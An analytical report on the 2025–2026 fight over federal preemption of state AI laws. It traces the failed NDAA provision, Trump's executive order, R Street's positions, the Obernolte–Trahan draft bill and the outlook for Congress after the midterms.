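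Ten whistleblower organizations and seven individuals, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, raised a related objection on December 2. Many states protect employees who report violations of state law. The group argued that if Congress voided the state AI laws, employees would keep "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist" (Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025)).

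Some opponents of preemption were especially worried that it would override California's SB 53, which protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks even when the company has broken no law. They supported a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers but refused to accept it in exchange for preemption, because overriding state laws would leave employees with fewer violations to report. Employees could still report fraud or other breaches of general law, but such laws often don't cover the dangers SB 53 was written for.

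### Members of Congress

Democrats began organizing against the provision before Trump endorsed it. On November 17, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "a poison pill" and added "we will block it" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*). Three days later, Senator Markey's office (2025) released a letter urging Senate Democrats to commit to opposing the defense bill if it contained the provision.

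In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus surveyed its members, and a supermajority voted to oppose any preemption or moratorium in that year's NDAA, so a narrower draft would not have satisfied them.

Eighty-one House Democrats also opposed both the NDAA provision and the draft executive order in a November 26 letter to congressional leaders, published by Representative Matsui's office (2025). They noted that OpenAI and Meta had welcomed SB 53. Their support made it harder for the companies to call the law a serious threat, although OpenAI had praised it as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", which is compatible with wanting a single federal standard.

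Punchbowl's reporters had heard from moderate Democrats and members from California who were interested in a federal AI law that would override state laws. But they wanted the federal standard first, as did several conservative Republicans. An agreement with these members would have had to look more like the bargain Carnegie described than like a moratorium.

The Republican opponents cared most about children's safety and states' power. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said the provision would stop states from banning deepfake pornography and protecting children online. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said "Federalism must be preserved" (The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025)). Hawley was describing a very broad ban, and some of the drafts under discussion may have exempted deepfake and child-safety laws.

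Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also objected in November. By December 2 Sanders's office was more guarded. It answered The Daily Signal's question about the provision by saying that she supported Trump's leadership on AI and looked forward to working with his administration (Adams (2025), in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*). Trump's endorsement may have made some Republicans less willing to criticize the plan, but it did not win over enough of them.

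### The poll

The Institute for Family Studies, which opposed preemption, commissioned a YouGov poll of American voters that month. The poll asked about Congress putting a provision into "a military spending bill that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The institute reported that 57 percent were opposed, 19 percent were in favor and 24 percent were unsure (Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*). Among Trump voters, 43 percent were opposed and 25 percent were in favor. The institute advertised "majorities across parties", although fewer than half of Trump voters were opposed.

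The institute did not publish the sample size with the results and offered the methodology only on request (Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025)). The question included no argument for preemption and did not mention federal rules that might replace state ones. Some respondents may have objected only to putting AI policy in a military bill. The poll is decent evidence that a bare ban was unpopular, but weak evidence of what voters would have thought of a federal standard.

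### Scalise gives up

Everett (2025) reported in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* that the White House and its allies kept pushing for preemption over the Thanksgiving recess. On December 1 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said the proposal "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet". Rogers planned to release the final bill three days later.

On December 2, Scalise conceded to reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", though he said Republican leaders were "still looking at other places". PYMNTS also quoted him as saying that the NDAA is a bill "you have to build a separate coalition on". Rogers said the provision had "lost its momentum" and lacked support. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said the White House was still looking for a version that preserved states' rights, but that both sides were "kind of dug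 in".

The Armed Services leaders released the final text on December 8, without the provision. The House passed the bill 312–112 on December 10, the Senate passed it 77–20 on December 17, and Trump signed it the next day.

The law still contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many were meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and others required it to develop standards for its own use. The negotiators were evidently willing to legislate on AI in the defense bill, so preemption must have failed for more specific reasons.

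### Why it failed

The need for Democratic votes best explains why the attempt failed. Republicans had avoided the filibuster in July by using budget reconciliation, but they could not do that with the defense bill. They held 53 Senate seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes, plus one more for each Republican who defected.

Judging by the final vote, leaders might have been able to include the provision and still pass the bill. The bill received 77 votes in the Senate, so it could have lost 17 and still reached 60. But leaders would have had to risk the defense bill to find out whether the provision would lose more votes than that. Everett reported that they would not let the AI fight stop the bill from passing.

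Republican divisions made the problem worse, but even a united party would have fallen short of 60 votes. The four-corners custom brought Democratic opposition into the talks before any vote. Party leaders could perhaps have overruled Rogers, since this was only a custom, but Jeffries's remark on December 1 suggests that they had not started negotiating with House Democratic leaders.

It is harder to tell how much the missing text mattered. Democrats who wanted a federal standard had no public proposal to support, while opponents could campaign against the moratorium they already knew from July. But the text was probably missing because the supporters had not decided what they wanted. Several drafts were still circulating a week before Thanksgiving, and publishing one might have driven away some of the idea's few supporters.

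Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited a "widespread and powerful coalition" of parents, workers, faith leaders and state lawmakers (MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*). The letters may have strengthened some members' opposition. But Punchbowl had described the main obstacles on November 17, before the coalition sent any letters, and the whistleblowers wrote theirs on the day Scalise gave up.

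### R Street's part in the negotiations

There is no evidence that R Street influenced the negotiations. Reporters identified Scalise, Sacks, Cruz and technology lobbyists as the people pushing for the provision, and Thierer did not claim in his essay to have had any role in the talks. Scalise and Trump had both announced their support before he published the essay.

Thierer's suggestion to combine a pause with federal rules resembled some of the drafts. The resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced them, because Punchbowl reported on November 17 that other supporters of preemption already wanted to include federal standards in the next attempt.

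His influence on the budget-bill moratorium is easier to trace, but he said he had not written any of the language before Congress (R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*). He may have spoken privately with congressional staff in November, but nothing in the public record shows that any such conversations changed the drafts or won the provision any votes.

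## R Street's position after the defeat, December 2025 to December 2026

On December 11, 2025, the day after the House passed the final defense bill without preemption, Trump signed the executive order that the White House had held back in November. In his November essay, Thierer had described this sort of action as a fallback if Congress failed to pass a law.

### The executive order

The order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", works through federal agencies:

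- The Attorney General sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department reviews existing state laws and identifies the "onerous" ones.
- States with such laws can lose money from BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband networks.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
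- White House officials draft a preemption bill for Congress, with limits on how far it reaches into child safety and data centers.

The order could not preempt state law by itself, because an executive order only instructs the executive branch. A state AI law stays in force until Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. An agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it that power. The privacy group EPIC was still making this point almost a year later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

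The task force also needs legal grounds to sue. It could argue that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute, violates the First Amendment or places too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. The commerce argument is closest to Thierer's complaint about the Sacramento Effect, but it is hard to win because a state law can change how companies behave across the country and still be constitutional. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

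The broadband condition doesn't override state laws either. A state can keep its AI law and give up the money, much as it could have under the last version of the budget-bill moratorium.

In *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, R Street called the order "a welcome development" and expected it to put "partial guardrails" on the states until Congress wrote a national framework. R Street suggested that the task force start with the state laws that companies and others had complained about in a Justice Department inquiry that summer.

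R Street also warned agencies not to use the order to expand their powers without clear authority from Congress. It thought the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration were already overregulating AI and autonomous systems. This position is principled, but it leaves the order with little force. Congress has never clearly put the Federal Communications Commission in charge of AI models, so by R Street's test the commission probably shouldn't set a standard that overrides state laws. The order's remaining tools against those laws are lawsuits and the threat to broadband money.

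### The January letter

On January 28, 2026, R Street joined a coalition that asked Congress to temporarily preempt "certain state laws and regulations" on AI. The signed copy, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations Specific to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has 43 signatories, including Thierer as R Street's resident senior fellow for technology and innovation. R Street posted the text on its site as *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026).

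Most of the signers represented conservative or free-market groups. Three represented large technology trade associations: NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

The signers called their approach "targeted" but did not say which laws to preempt or for how long. They argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a lasting framework while existing laws still applied. In November Thierer had suggested that Congress could pair a pause with rules on model safety and chatbots. The coalition's letter contains no such suggestion, so it is closer to the bare moratorium the Senate had rejected.

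### The White House framework

The White House sent Congress its own outline on March 20, 2026, asking it to preempt state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome (Kim and O'Brien, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, AP, 2026). R Street supported the outline, including its advice not to create a new federal AI regulator, and was cautious only about the parts on online safety, copyright and speech.

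R Street's response, *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, was clearer about scope than the January signers had been. Congress would preempt mainly "matters involving large frontier AI labs and models", while many other state policies would remain unchanged or face light limits. That scope is much easier to defend than a pause on every law that singles out AI, because differing state rules on frontier models do the most to regulate other states' residents.

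R Street was much less willing to accept strict federal rules. Days earlier, Senator Blackburn, who had abandoned the July 2025 compromise, had introduced a 291-page AI bill with many new federal mandates and broad liability for developers. R Street called the bill a European-style "regulate-first" plan and said Congress must reject it entirely.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike Scalise in 2025, they published the full text, and two more members from each party backed them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page draft would preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy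 AI.

In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. Private auditors, licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would check the developers. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

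Accounts differ on what the draft bill would do to state frontier laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists Illinois's new frontier law, SB 315, among those the draft would not override. But Roll Call quotes a document from Trahan's office saying that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal standards instead. Trahan's office is the better authority on its own bill, and the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

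Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, criticized the draft, calling preemption a "non-starter", and NetChoice objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the bill traded away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". That is unfair, because the draft contains new duties for developers and leaves laws on AI use in place. She had more reason to worry about future disputes, because a company could argue that a law on what chatbots may tell children regulates how the company trains its chatbots.

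In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it.

R Street does not appear to have published a view of the draft by name, but its earlier proposals suggest its view would be mixed. In September 2025 Thierer wanted to take authority over frontier models away from the states and give the same federal center a larger role, and the draft would do both. But he also wanted Congress to stop states from requiring bias audits, and the draft would leave most such laws in place because they cover the use of AI. The draft's mandatory audits and large fines also go well beyond the "light-touch" framework R Street had asked for in March.

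In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as drawn from the larger draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

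### The online safety deal

A week after the draft came out, R Street opposed a different route to preemption. Reporters had learned that the White House was considering a deal in which large technology companies would support several online safety bills in exchange for some preemption of state AI laws. In R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills is a Bad Deal* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow urged the companies, the public and lawmakers to reject it.

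They expected the package to contain three bills. The Kids Online Safety Act would give platforms a legal duty to protect minors from harms such as anxiety and depression. The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The NO FAKES Act would target unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

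Thierer and Withrow objected mainly on constitutional grounds. They argued that the Kids Online Safety Act would have the government decide which speech harms children and would force platforms to take down anything that might conceivably do so. The version they discussed, which the Senate passed in 2024, was narrower than they described. It required reasonable care in designing features and did not stop minors from searching for content on their own. Still, a platform that feared lawsuits might well hide lawful material about depression.

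On the app store bill, they wrote that courts had found mandates for age verification and parental notice unconstitutional. A judge's December 2025 order blocking Texas's version of the bill supports this. But age verification is not always unconstitutional, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages, although a law that covers every app is much harder to justify than one that covers pornography.

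Thierer and Withrow also doubted that the deal would preempt much state law. They feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would let existing state rules stand and new ones follow while Congress added federal rules on top. They admitted that the details were unknown, so they were guessing about an unpublished text, as many critics of the NDAA provision had. Their complaint also fits awkwardly with R Street's statement in March that a federal framework need not preempt all state AI laws. The two are compatible if they objected that the deal would spare even state frontier laws, but they complained more generally that it would not "comprehensively preempt" state regulation.

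In November, Thierer had written that Congress could address "issues involving AI chatbots and child safety" alongside preemption. Rejecting the June deal was consistent with this. He had not endorsed any particular bill, R Street had already criticized the Kids Online Safety Act, and the first two bills in the package mainly concern social media and app stores.

Thierer's openness to child-safety rules offered little to lawmakers who wanted binding ones. R Street also opposed two chatbot bills in July 2026, when Fito Akinrinade's *Beyond the Screen* (R Street Institute, 2026) argued against the GUARD Act, which would ban personalized AI chatbots for anyone under 18, and the CHATBOT Act, which might force companies to verify ages. The Take It Down Act, which Thierer had praised in November, deals with a different problem. More generally, R Street had recommended "less-restrictive alternatives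 to regulation", such as teaching people about AI.

The rejection is also some evidence that R Street was not simply siding with the technology companies, since R Street asked them to refuse a deal that would have given them part of what both wanted.

### The November predictions

Thierer had predicted that congressional inaction would "open the floodgates to even more confusing and costly regulations in 2026". The prediction is hard to test because he gave no number. MultiState counted 28 state laws from 2025 that put requirements on private companies, which is the natural baseline, but it is unclear how many such laws states enacted in 2026. A year after his prediction, Thierer wrote that the patchwork had "ballooned over this past session", again without giving a count.

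The new frontier laws support him better than a total would, because they set different rules for the same few models. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, as The Paypers (2026) noted in *New York RAISE Act*.

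So far, though, they cause little confusion. A developer can meet both reporting deadlines by following New York's. And New York's publishing and reporting duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, not to the small firms Thierer worried about most.

His other warning was that state laws "could slow or even reverse" the growth of AI investment. That growth showed no sign of reversing in the first months of 2026. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen wrote in April that infrastructure growth was at a record, and argued that this would not happen if regulation were "truly crushing innovation".

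Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the November midterms, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). But share prices don't measure infrastructure spending, and the drop followed a change in Congress, not a new state law.

Branch's argument does little to rebut a forecast, because New York's law had not taken effect by early December 2026 and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. Even after that, total investment will be a poor measure of the laws' effect, because it could keep rising, but more slowly than it would have without them. Evidence of what companies spend on compliance, or of products they withhold from certain states, would be more useful.

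### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Thierer predicted in R Street's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), published the day after the election, that a Democratic Congress would not pass comprehensive AI legislation. He expected Congress to spend its time on investigations and subpoenas while states passed more laws on chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robots. He thought small application providers would suffer most, and he worried about the future of open-source AI.

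He is probably right that a comprehensive law is unlikely, because the Senate filibuster will still require votes from both parties and Trump can veto whatever passes. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with the White House and the courts involved.

A narrower law has better prospects than Thierer's forecast might suggest. Smith thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard, though one that would not end the patchwork of state laws. Trahan has already backed uniform rules for frontier developers. Senator Cantwell, who helped strike the moratorium in July 2025 and is likely to lead the Commerce Committee, has her own frontier framework. Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary for the libertarian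 Cato Institute, that a federal law would help only if it preempted state laws.

Bullock says the administration's attitude to AI's security risks also changed markedly after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. Trump then ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In June, however, the White House was still skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Democrats are unlikely to give up state laws without such requirements.

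As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted state AI laws, and it is unclear whether the fiscal 2027 NDAA will do so. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved their versions of the bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The known disputes over AI in the bill concern other subjects. Senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI, Gold reported in September (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). On November 17, Tiahrt was still urging Congress to keep out provisions he thought would hurt the AI chip industry (2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Negotiators could still add preemption to the final text, as Scalise had hoped they would a year earlier.
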